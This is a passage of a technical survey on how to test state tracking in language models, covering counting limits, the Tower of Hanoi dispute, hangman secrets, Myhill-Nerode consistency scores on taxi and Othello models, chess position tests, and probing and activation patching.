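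Across 126 model variants, the counts stayed close to the truth up to a certain length, which was always far below the amount of text the model could accept. Beyond that limit, accuracy dropped abruptly, and the models began to give round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, often far from the right answer. Changing the letter or the separator moved the limit for several models, sometimes with little change in the number of tokens.

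Written reasoning helped surprisingly little. In Dai and Fan's comparison, the reasoning versions of models often used several times as many tokens as the standard versions, but their limit was only slightly higher or even lower. A model could in principle number the letters one by one in its notes, but companies hide much of their models' reasoning, so it is hard to tell how often the models tried this.

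Dai and Fan conclude that the models run out of a finite supply of internal states for counting. Their test is a good way to find a limit on approximate rather than exact counting, since a model could be off by 49 on average on a row of 1,000 letters and still pass. All the updates are identical, so the test cannot show whether a model can follow changes whose order matters. A low limit may also partly reflect the difficulty of telling identical letters apart, which most stories and programs do not require.

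### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The results of Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) in *The Illusion of Thinking* clearly show how much test conditions matter. The researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks. The model had to write out every move, and a simulator checked each one. Solving the puzzle requires both choosing moves and keeping track of where the disks are.

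Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and similar models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well within their token limits. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as signs of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

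Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised three main objections:

- Long solutions might not fit into the output, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short.
- In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, groups of actors and their agents cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The test included groups of six or more pairs with a boat for three, which have no solution, and counted every failure to solve them against the models.
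- Several models could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, so they seemed to know the method.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles was right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from a revised version. They pointed out that the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

The output limit does not explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen estimates about ten tokens per move, so the 255-move solution for eight disks takes some 2,550 tokens, and the models could use 64,000. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped before they had to. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the models were making wrong moves, typically around move 40 with eight disks.

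*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the same question by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but this is weak evidence of ability because repeating one pattern, in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, solves the puzzle at any size. The model had far more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

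The program-writing result does not show that the models could track the disks, because the program does the tracking. This program is common enough that the models had probably seen it in training. Lawsen also ran too few trials for a reliable estimate.

Later that year, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) described a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, by splitting the work into small separate calls. This makes it hard to argue that language models face a fundamental barrier at eight disks. But it is a different test, because the system passes the current position from one call to the next and the model never has to follow a long history.

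The original result still supports a narrower but useful claim. The reasoning models of mid-2025 often made mistakes within the first hundred moves of a puzzle whose method they knew, and letting them write more would not have prevented this. Those mistakes fit Sinha and colleagues' account of models that know what to do but carry it out unreliably. They do not show that the models could not reason, or what current models would do.

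### Secrets that the model must not write down

Some tests ask the model to choose the hidden state. In hangman, it picks a word and tells the user which guessed letters are correct. Another example is Mozer and colleagues' number game, in which Gemini gave contradictory replies. Before interpreting the result, a tester should check whether the system has anywhere to store its choice.

In an ordinary chat, a model may have nowhere to keep a secret number. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) went through the possible places in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*. The model's weights do not change during a conversation. The system may store activations to save time, but it computes them from the text, so they contain no choice the model never wrote down. The model could write the secret in its hidden reasoning, but many systems delete that after each turn. Some newer ones keep it, including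 recent Claude models by default and OpenAI's models if a developer requests it.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system without private memory cannot reliably keep to a secret it has chosen. Suppose the board shows "a _ _ l e", which fits both "apple" and "angle", and the user guesses "p". The right reply depends on the chosen word, but the system sees the same text in both cases, so it has the same probability of giving each reply. The proof covers systems that might have chosen either word. A model that always picked "apple" could work out its choice again each turn and stay consistent without memory.

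To test real systems, Baldelli and colleagues copied each conversation after four turns. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the game so far. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. Four open models passed between 2% and 12% of the time when the system deleted their reasoning after each turn, and between 82% and 98% of the time when it kept the reasoning.

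The low scores therefore reflect the system's lack of private memory, not poor state tracking by the models. Baldelli and colleagues also tried four memory add-ons that store and search past conversation. None scored above 14% on hangman, because the secret word had never been part of the conversation. Models that rewrote a short private note every turn scored from 76% to 100%.

Contradictions during the game are more informative. Even a system without a secret can avoid them by tracking which words or numbers still fit its earlier replies, which are all visible in the conversation. A system that contradicts itself has failed to track that state.

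Kocakir and Ugurdag tested ChatGPT Voice in five number-guessing games. The assistant said it had chosen a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, it said how many digits were in the right place and how many were in the number but misplaced. A program picked each guess from the numbers that fitted all the replies so far. The assistant contradicted itself in every game, between the fourth and the seventh guess. In one game, 73685 was the only number that fitted the first six replies, but when the program guessed it, the assistant said that only two digits were right.

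Five games on one account are a small sample, but each contradiction is certain because no number fits all the replies. By the fifth guess, a simulated player that ignored all earlier replies had contradicted itself in 79% of games, and one that took them into account on 95% of turns had done so in 12%.

Consistent replies do not prove that the model chose a number. Games against a simulated player that had no secret, but always gave a reply that fitted its earlier ones, took 5.92 guesses on average, exactly as many as games against a player with a real secret. To test whether a model can keep a secret, a tester should give it a place for private notes and check what it writes there. To test only whether it can answer correctly about a hidden number, it is simpler to put the number in a message that the user does not see.

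### A checklist for the remaining settings

1. Set an output budget that is large enough. Estimate how many tokens a written record of every state would take, allow several times as many, and report how many answers reached the limit. Reasoning models ran out of tokens on some LEAPS questions, and a cut-off answer can easily pass for a tracking error. Count answers that the model deliberately cut short separately too.
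2. Keep the answer format simple, and report invalid answers instead of dropping them. In the counting test, 501 of 9,797 answers contained no valid single number. Leaving such answers out can make a model look more reliable than it is, and counting them all as tracking errors can make it look worse at tracking.
3. Prefer free answers to multiple choice, unless the options are part of the ability being tested. Options help models that know only part of the answer. Suppose a model can tell only whether the number of swaps among five objects was odd or even. If the test offers the right arrangement and four random wrong ones, the model will be right about 39% of the time instead of 20%. If it has to write the arrangement itself, it will be right only one time in 60.
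4. Report both the share of completely correct states and the share of correct parts. A model that gets each of eight variables right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all eight right only 43% of the time. Partial credit has the opposite problem. After one move between two of seven boxes, repeating the opening description gets five boxes right, or 71%. The score for parts should therefore cover only the parts that have changed, or stand next to the score of that baseline.
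5. Use several wordings for the same series of updates, since format alone made a large difference for small models in StateBench. Choose the wordings before seeing any results, and report the score for each one as well as the average.
6. Publish the exact prompt, the model version, the reasoning setting, the tools available and some complete answers. Without these, nobody else can tell which of the three conditions the test used.

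## Testing whether equal states get equal treatment

Testing the same-state claim requires comparing pairs of stories. If two stories leave the boxes in the same state, every later move is possible after both or after neither. Some later move must be possible after only one of the stories if they leave the boxes in different states. For example, if the key ends up in Box 3 in only one story, "Remove the key from Box 3" makes sense only after that story.

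Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a test in 2024 and used it on the taxi models mentioned earlier. The test needs only a model's outputs, not its activations.

### Defining a state by what can follow

The test comes from the theory of *finite automata*. A finite automaton has finitely many states, the update table δ introduced earlier, a starting state, and a list of acceptable states. Here every state is acceptable except a single "reject" state. Any illegal move leads to it, and no move leads out. A series of moves is legal if it never reaches the reject state.

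In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed how to find the states of such a system from its legal sequences alone. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can describe a set of legal sequences exactly when the histories fall into finitely many groups of equivalent histories. The smallest such automaton has one state for each group.

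Two histories that reach the same state allow exactly the same continuations. For any two different states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other, though even the shortest such continuation may be many steps long.

### Why legal next moves are weak evidence

Researchers had often tested models of this kind by checking whether their next move was legal. A model that correctly judges the legality of every possible next move after every history has recovered the whole automaton. But Vafa and colleagues use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show that a model can be right nearly always and have recovered none of it.

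Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and n rows. They continue until the grid is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full.

A "model" that picks one of the seven columns at random, without using the history, has no information about the board but still scores over 99%. With 1,000 rows, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%. Every move is legal in those states.

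Longer continuations show that the random model doesn't distinguish between boards. If column 1 has room for two more discs on one board and five on another, the moves "1, 1" are legal on both, but "1, 1, 1" is legal only on the second. The random model gives "1, 1, 1" the same probability on both boards.

### Three scores

Vafa and colleagues measure this by comparing the continuations that separate two states in reality with those that separate them for the model. The model *accepts* a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01. L(q) is the set of continuations that are legal from state q, and M(s) is the set that the model accepts after history s.

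The *true boundary* B(q1, q2) contains the continuations that are legal from both q1 and q2 until the last step, which is legal only from q1. The *model's boundary* Bm(s1, s2) contains the continuations that the model accepts after both histories, s1 and s2, until the last step, which it accepts only after s1. In the formulas, ∩ means "in both sets", \ means "in the first set but not the second", and vertical bars give the size of a set.

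For two histories that reach different states:

distinction precision = |Bm(s1, s2) ∩ (L(q1) \ L(q2))| / |Bm(s1, s2)|

distinction recall = |B(q1, q2) ∩ (M(s1) \ M(s2))| / |B(q1, q2)|

Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of the real distinctions that the model makes.

*Compression precision* applies the first formula to two histories that reach the same state. No real distinction exists between them, so the numerator is always zero. A pair scores 0 if the model makes any distinction and 1 if it makes none.

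To see how the scores work, consider a version of the game with two columns and two rows, and a model whose only rule is never to play the same column three times in a row. After the history "1", column 2 has room for two discs, and after "2" it has room for one. The true boundary consists of three continuations: "2, 2", "1, 2, 2" and "2, 1, 2". The model rejects "2, 2" after the history "2", because that would put three discs in column 2 in a row, but accepts the other two continuations after both histories. Its recall is 1/3, and its precision is 1 because the one distinction it makes is part of the true boundary.

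The same model fails on compression. The histories "1, 2" and "2, 1" lead to the same board, but the model rejects "2, 2" after the first and accepts it after the second. The random model accepts everything after every history, so its compression precision is perfect but its distinction recall is zero. A tester therefore has to report both kinds of score.

A long game has too many continuations to check them all, so the researchers sampled. For compression, they drew 30 continuations from the model after one history in each pair and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. The pair fails if the model rejects even one. More samples could only reveal more rejections, so the reported scores are, if anything, too high.

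### Taxi rides through Manhattan

The main experiment used records of New York taxi rides from early 2014. Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each training example gives a ride's origin and destination, then compass directions such as "N" or "SW", then an end marker. The state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination, so there are about 21 million states.

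The researchers made three training sets. The first contained the shortest route for each ride (2.9 million routes, 120 million tokens). The second contained the shortest routes after the researchers added random, traffic-like delays to the streets (31 million routes, 1.7 billion tokens). The third contained random walks (91 million routes, 4.7 billion tokens). They trained a transformer with 89.3 million parameters on the first set and one with 1.5 billion parameters on each of the other two.

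| Training data | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three trained models score very well on the two measures on the left, one of which is a probe that reads the taxi's location from the activations. On new trips, 97% of the shortest-route model's routes were the shortest. Yet in nine pairs out of ten, that model treated two ways of reaching the same place as if they led to different places.

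The random-walk model scored 100% on compression when the researchers checked only one further turn, but 50% when they checked whole continuations.

They also tested whether the inconsistency had practical consequences. At each step of a new trip, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that kept the destination reachable. The table shows the share of routes that remained legal and reached the destination.

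| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes average about 39 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of them would include any detour. About a third failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to ruin most of the routes that had one. This is the most persuasive result for the two shortest-route models, because it does not depend on how the test defines "accept".

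The distinction scores depend on that definition because they treat an unlikely turn as an illegal one. A navigator that had a perfect map but always took the shortest route would give other legal turns almost no probability. It would accept few of the continuations in the true boundary, so its recall would be low. The model's recall of 0.20 may therefore partly reflect which turns it learned to prefer. The compression score of 0.10 is harder to explain this way, since such a navigator would continue identically from the same place.

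### How much depends on the threshold

For the random-walk model, Vafa and colleagues repeated the test on a smaller sample with other thresholds.

| Minimum probability for each turn | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They conclude that the model's map is incoherent at every threshold, because no row of the table is perfect. But a model that passes 79% of compression pairs and finds 97% of real distinctions looks much better than one that passes 46%. The theory gives no basis for choosing a threshold, so a tester should publish the whole table.

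The score is also very strict. If each of the 30 continuations has about 70 turns, a pair passes only if the model is consistent on all 2,100. A model with a 1 in 3,000 chance of being inconsistent on each turn, independent of the others, would fail about half its pairs. A compression precision of 0.50 could therefore come from a very inaccurate map or from a good map with rare errors.

### A missing map or an unreliable one

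Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same random-walk model's activations on 146 compression pairs, 94 of which had failed. In every pair, including the failed ones, the activations at the end of both histories encoded the correct intersection. The failures therefore arose after the model had represented both routes as leading to the same place.

The next test kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination. For each of 60 intersections, it used two routes of 12 moves and destinations in seven distance ranges. Compression precision was 0.983 when the destination was at most 4 moves away and 0.167 when it was more than 60 away. The routes were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. Between the same two distance ranges, illegal turns rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand.

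Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to overlap between the activation patterns that represent different intersections. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for a wrong one can become stronger. Such situations rarely occur in the training data. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every turn, compression precision rose from 0.524 to 0.691. This supports their explanation, although nearly a third of the pairs still failed.

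The same method reliably identified the current intersection for only 13% and 17% of intersections in the two models trained on shortest routes, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk model. A classifier trained for the purpose identified the intersection at 92% of positions in the shortest-route model, so the model held some information about location, but the researchers found little sign that it had learned how the streets connect. The 2024 conclusion holds up for the two models trained on shortest routes. The random-walk model is better described as using a good map unreliably than as having no map.

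The distinction matters for deciding what to fix, even though the directions are wrong either way. A model that lacks a map might learn one from more varied training data, while a model that makes mistakes only on long rides may need more practice on them. A tester without access to activations can partly distinguish the two cases by keeping the histories fixed and varying the length of the continuation, as in the destination experiment. If pairs fail even on short continuations, the model has probably confused the states themselves.

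Other researchers have used the taxi test to compare training methods. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token, and reported a compression precision of 0.71. Beckmann and colleagues measured 0.556 for a released model trained this way, and 0.523 for a network of the same size with ordinary training. Because the score depends so much on the settings, comparisons are safest when one team tests all the models with the same program.

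*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies compression and distinction to the network's neurons. The compression score for two inputs that lead to the same state is the number of neurons active in both divided by the number active in either. The distinction score for two inputs that lead to different states is 1 minus this ratio. This approach needs no probability threshold for continuations. However, two inputs can activate the same neurons because they contain similar words, so the tester has to vary the wording.

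### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues found a sharper contrast in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. They tested two existing transformers, one trained on championship games and the other on randomly generated legal games. The two had scored about equally on earlier tests based on legal next moves and probes.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games with 10% random moves |
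|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

In Othello, as in Manhattan, the model trained on random data was more consistent. It nearly always treated two openings that led to the same board alike, while the model trained on championship games never did. Experts reach only a small part of the possible positions and rarely make bad moves, so their games contain little evidence about which other moves are legal.

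The test for general language models used puzzles about three people in three seats. Statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" rule out some of the six possible arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements that remain, and a new statement is legal if it fits at least one of them. The models reasoned in writing and then judged whether a statement was possible. The test used five statements for each compression pair, and a pair failed if the model's two judgements of any statement differed.

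| Model | Solves complete puzzles | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

(The paper's text says that no model exceeded 40% on compression, but its table gives 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B.) These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

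These scores are also easy to over-interpret. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors. Its judgements of a statement after two equivalent histories will agree 73% of the time, and all five pairs of judgements will agree about 21% of the time, which is GPT-4's score. Such a model would have no systematic tendency to treat equivalent histories differently, but its ordinary mistakes would still produce a very low score because all five pairs must agree. GPT-4's perfect score on complete puzzles doesn't rule this out, because those puzzles leave only one possible arrangement, and judging a statement against several is harder.

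### Teaching the model a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for equal treatment in how a model learns. They gave every state a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on 100 labelled histories. Then they had it label other histories. If the model organizes what it knows by state, it should give the same label to histories that share a state, even when it has never seen their labels. The researchers repeated this with 100 sets of random labels and computed two scores:

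respecting state = P(same label | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different states)

They rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 means no better than chance. The method involves no continuations and no acceptance threshold.

On a walk along a line of five positions, every trained network's top choice was always a legal move. But a transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. In Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62. The same network scored 0.71 and 0.84 without any training on games, so training on games had not led it to use the board as a basis for new tasks.

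The networks tended to group states with the same legal next moves. When a network learned to write out the Othello board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same exits had similar activations. They note that this grouping has a benefit, because a model that confuses two such intersections will usually still make a legal turn. This also helps explain why next-move tests miss so many errors.

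In the best-known experiment from the 2025 paper, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned from 20 billion tokens to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is exact). In Newton's physics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and it determines the force of gravity, F ∝ m1m2/r². Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to predict this force, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all nonsensical, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m1)). A simple method given the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

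The main version of this experiment has a flaw. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects the planet's orbit around a much heavier star, so even an ideal observer could not have recovered the law from the positions. The better evidence comes from a second version with two bodies of similar mass, where both masses can be inferred from the motion. The researchers again got a nonsensical formula.

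A model could predict every position without representing force if it described each orbit by the shape of its ellipse and the planet's place on it. The experiment shows that the tested model did not carry Newton's state over to the new task, but the model may still have had a coherent description of the motion. The follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), also treats the reason for the failure as an open question.

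### Chess positions, compared by their legal moves

Legal continuations can also be used to grade a state that a model writes out. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the moves of a chess game and asked for the resulting position in standard notation. Counting correct squares is a poor way to grade the answer, because a position whose only mistake is a missing king has 63 of 64 squares right but is useless.

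They therefore played random series of moves from the position GPT-4o had written and measured what fraction were also legal from the true position (precision). Recall is the fraction of series legal from the true position that are also legal from the written one. With series of four moves, average precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games, cut off after 5 moves, to 0.015 for the longest, which had 50. A random position from early in a game would score about 0.0008, so even the worst results contained some correct information.

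Longer series of moves reveal more errors but take more samples to test. If a fraction p of moves remains legal at each step, only a fraction pᵐ of the series stay legal for m steps, so the number of attempts a simple sampler needs to find one grows exponentially with m. Harang and colleagues instead estimate the chance of staying legal at each step separately and multiply the estimates, so the number of samples they need grows only with about the square of m.

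GPT-4o could score low even when it had kept track of the game, because it also had to produce a compact notation. The researchers warn that other prompts could change the results substantially. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

### Legal games that nobody would play

If a model has learned the rules for updating a state, it should handle any legal history, including one unlike its training data. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, tested this with networks trained on 10 million human chess games. After every move, a network had to give the full position as 75 labels, with 64 for the squares and the rest for whose turn it is, castling rights, possible en passant captures and two move counters. An answer counted as correct only if all 75 labels were right.

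The test sets contained 10,000 new human games and 10,000 games of random legal moves. Random games averaged 328 moves (counting each player's move separately), compared with 69 for human games. A lower score on the random games might therefore reflect only their length, so the researchers also made a set of random games cut to the lengths of the human ones. The table gives the results for the largest networks, with 35 to 43 million parameters.

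| Network | Human games | Random games, same lengths | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% |

(SLiCE, like Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet, is a recurrent network.) On human games, the four models scored almost the same. On random games of the same length, the transformer's error rate rose from 0.04% to 2.6%, about 65 times as high. Every move in the random games also occurred in training, so unfamiliar moves cannot explain the increase. Memorized openings do not explain the high scores on human games either. When Walker and Lyons removed every position reached by a series of moves found in the training data, accuracy stayed at 99.93% or above.

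Gated DeltaNet came second on the shorter random games but last on the full-length games, mainly because of errors in its move counts. It got the whole board right in 87% of positions but both counters right in only 66%. A tester who cares about where the pieces are should report board accuracy separately.

These networks learned much more than human habits, since they were still right in at least 96% of positions in random games of ordinary length. But the score of 99.96% on human games overstated how reliably they applied the rules. Each result comes from a single trained network, so small differences between designs may disappear if someone repeats the training.

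### Small changes of wording

Nobody can write down an automaton for ordinary conversation, but a tester can still edit a text so that the state changes in a known way. *PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2026) applied seven kinds of small edit to dialogues followed by a yes-or-no question. In one dialogue, A asks whether B left oranges in the garage, and B replies, "I left the watermelons there." Changing "watermelons" to "oranges" changes the answer. Other edits negate a verb, swap two objects, change a number, replace "all" with "some", replace "and" with "or", or insert an odd detail. Some edits leave the correct answer unchanged.

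The main measure is *robust accuracy*, which counts a dialogue as correct only if the model answers the original and all its edited versions correctly. On the dialogues edited by hand, GPT-3.5 got 71% of the originals and 71% of the edited versions right, but its robust accuracy was 43%. The best of the ten models, all small or old, reached 49%.

GPT-3.5 did equally well on edited and original dialogues, so the gap between its 71% accuracy and 43% robust accuracy does not show that the edits made the questions harder for it. Robust accuracy is lower because a dialogue counts only if the model answers every version correctly. If errors were independent, 71% accuracy on the original and its four edited versions would give a robust accuracy of only 18%. GPT-3.5 did better than that because its mistakes clustered in certain dialogues.

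Habitually giving the same answer can also raise a model's score. On the automatically generated dialogues, Llama 3.2 1B was right for 95% of the questions whose answer was "no" and 22% of those whose answer was "yes". It mostly answered "no", yet its robust accuracy was 48%, because it passed whenever the answer to every version of a dialogue was "no". A model that always gives the same answer fails any group in which at least one edit reverses the answer.

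Some edits also depend on convention. Vashistha and colleagues take "some grapefruits are in the playroom" to imply that not all of them are, and "apples or oranges" to mean one or the other but not both. Most listeners would agree in casual conversation, but a strict reading is not a failure to track state.

### Running the test on a large language model

For most large models, a tester can't get the probabilities of every possible continuation, and when the model reasons in writing, there are too many possible chains of thought to sum over. The practical test is the one used in the seating puzzles, where the model judges or answers the same follow-up after each of two histories. Even that small version took 1,000 answers per model for compression alone, with 100 pairs of histories and five statements judged after each history.

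The tester must also know which histories reach the same state. A real software project has no complete list of states, so the tester would need another way to establish that two series of edits leave it in the same state. For generated stories, a workable version of the test has five steps.

1. Generate pairs of histories that reach the same state by different routes, and pairs of the same length and similar wording that reach different states.
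2. After each history, ask the same follow-up questions, including some that require further updates. Among the pairs with different states, use follow-ups for which the correct answers differ.
3. Report how often the model's answers agree in the first kind of pair and differ in the second, alongside its accuracy on single questions. Two answers can agree and both be wrong.
4. Measure ordinary inconsistency by asking the same questions after one history in two wordings that keep every update and its order.
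5. Repeat the test with longer histories and with longer follow-ups, changing one at a time.

The fourth step would have made the seating puzzle results much easier to interpret. If GPT-4 had contradicted itself just as often when only the wording changed, its low compression score would have shown that its judgements were unstable rather than that it treated different routes to the same state differently.

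## Finding out which procedure a model uses

A model that correctly names the key's box after eight moves may have updated the key's location eight times, merged the moves in groups, or looked up the last sentence that mentions the key. Researchers use probes and interventions to find out which procedure it used. Both methods need access to the network's activations, so outside researchers can use them only on open models.

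### What a probe can and cannot show

Building a probe for the location of the key takes four steps.

1. Run the model on many stories in which the key's location is known at every point.
2. Save the activations at one layer and one word, such as the last word of each story.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the key's box from these numbers. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score for each box, and picks the box with the highest score.
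4. Test the classifier on new stories. Compare its accuracy with that of the same kind of probe on an untrained network, and with always giving the most common answer.

The classifier has to be simple because the activations may still contain the moves themselves. A powerful classifier could compute the key's location from them, so its accuracy would reflect its own tracking instead of the model's.

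Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also made a *control task* by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, which the word keeps wherever it appears. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

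| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real task, but the largest learned the random labels almost as well, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

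*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same random label, so the best possible solution is to memorize each word's label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes.

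A control for a state-tracking probe should use labels that depend on whatever surface feature the probe might exploit. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an intervention with a given hidden state will succeed. Interventions with early states succeed more often than those with late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and success. All 50 of the main probes did better than this control.

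As a control in the boxes task, a tester could give each possible last move a fixed random label. Randomly renaming the states would not work, because if the model represents the state, a probe can learn the new names as easily as the old ones.

### Changing the activations

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers often use *activation patching*.

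1. Write two stories that differ in one update and have different answers. In story A the first move takes the key to Box 2, and in story B it takes the key to Box 3.
2. Run the model on story A and save its activations.
3. Run it on story B, but replace the activations at a chosen layer and set of words with those from story A.
4. Measure how far the model's answer shifts from B's towards A's.

For the last step, let D be the logarithm of the probability of A's answer minus the logarithm of the probability of B's answer. The effect of the patch is

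(D with the patch − D on story B) / (D on story A − D on story B)

If D is 4 on story A, −4 on story B and 2 with the patch, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the patch completely restored A's answer, and 0 means that it made no difference.

Researchers can also shift the activations in a direction found with a probe. This test needs a control too, because any large change may disturb the answer. When Beckmann and colleagues edited the taxi model's representation of its current intersection, its next turn suited the new intersection in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted the patterns of random intersections.

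A patch copies everything the activations contain, so it does not by itself show which information mattered. In the beaker study, the information that mattered may have been only the word "drain". Probes and pairs of stories that differ as little as possible help narrow this down.

To show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers match its activations to the algorithm's variables and check that changing either has the same effect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching function can be arbitrarily complex. The evidence therefore depends on the assumption that networks store information in a simple form, usually a linear one.

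### The Othello board

The standard example of both methods is a network that plays Othello. Placing a disc flips every line of opposing discs between that disc and another of the player's own. One move can change many squares, so the list of moves does not directly give the current colour of each disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the moves, not the board or the rules. On new games, the model's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time. They also trained a network on data that excluded every game starting with one particular move out of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorized games cannot explain the result.

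Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the model's best layer, against about 26% on the untrained network.

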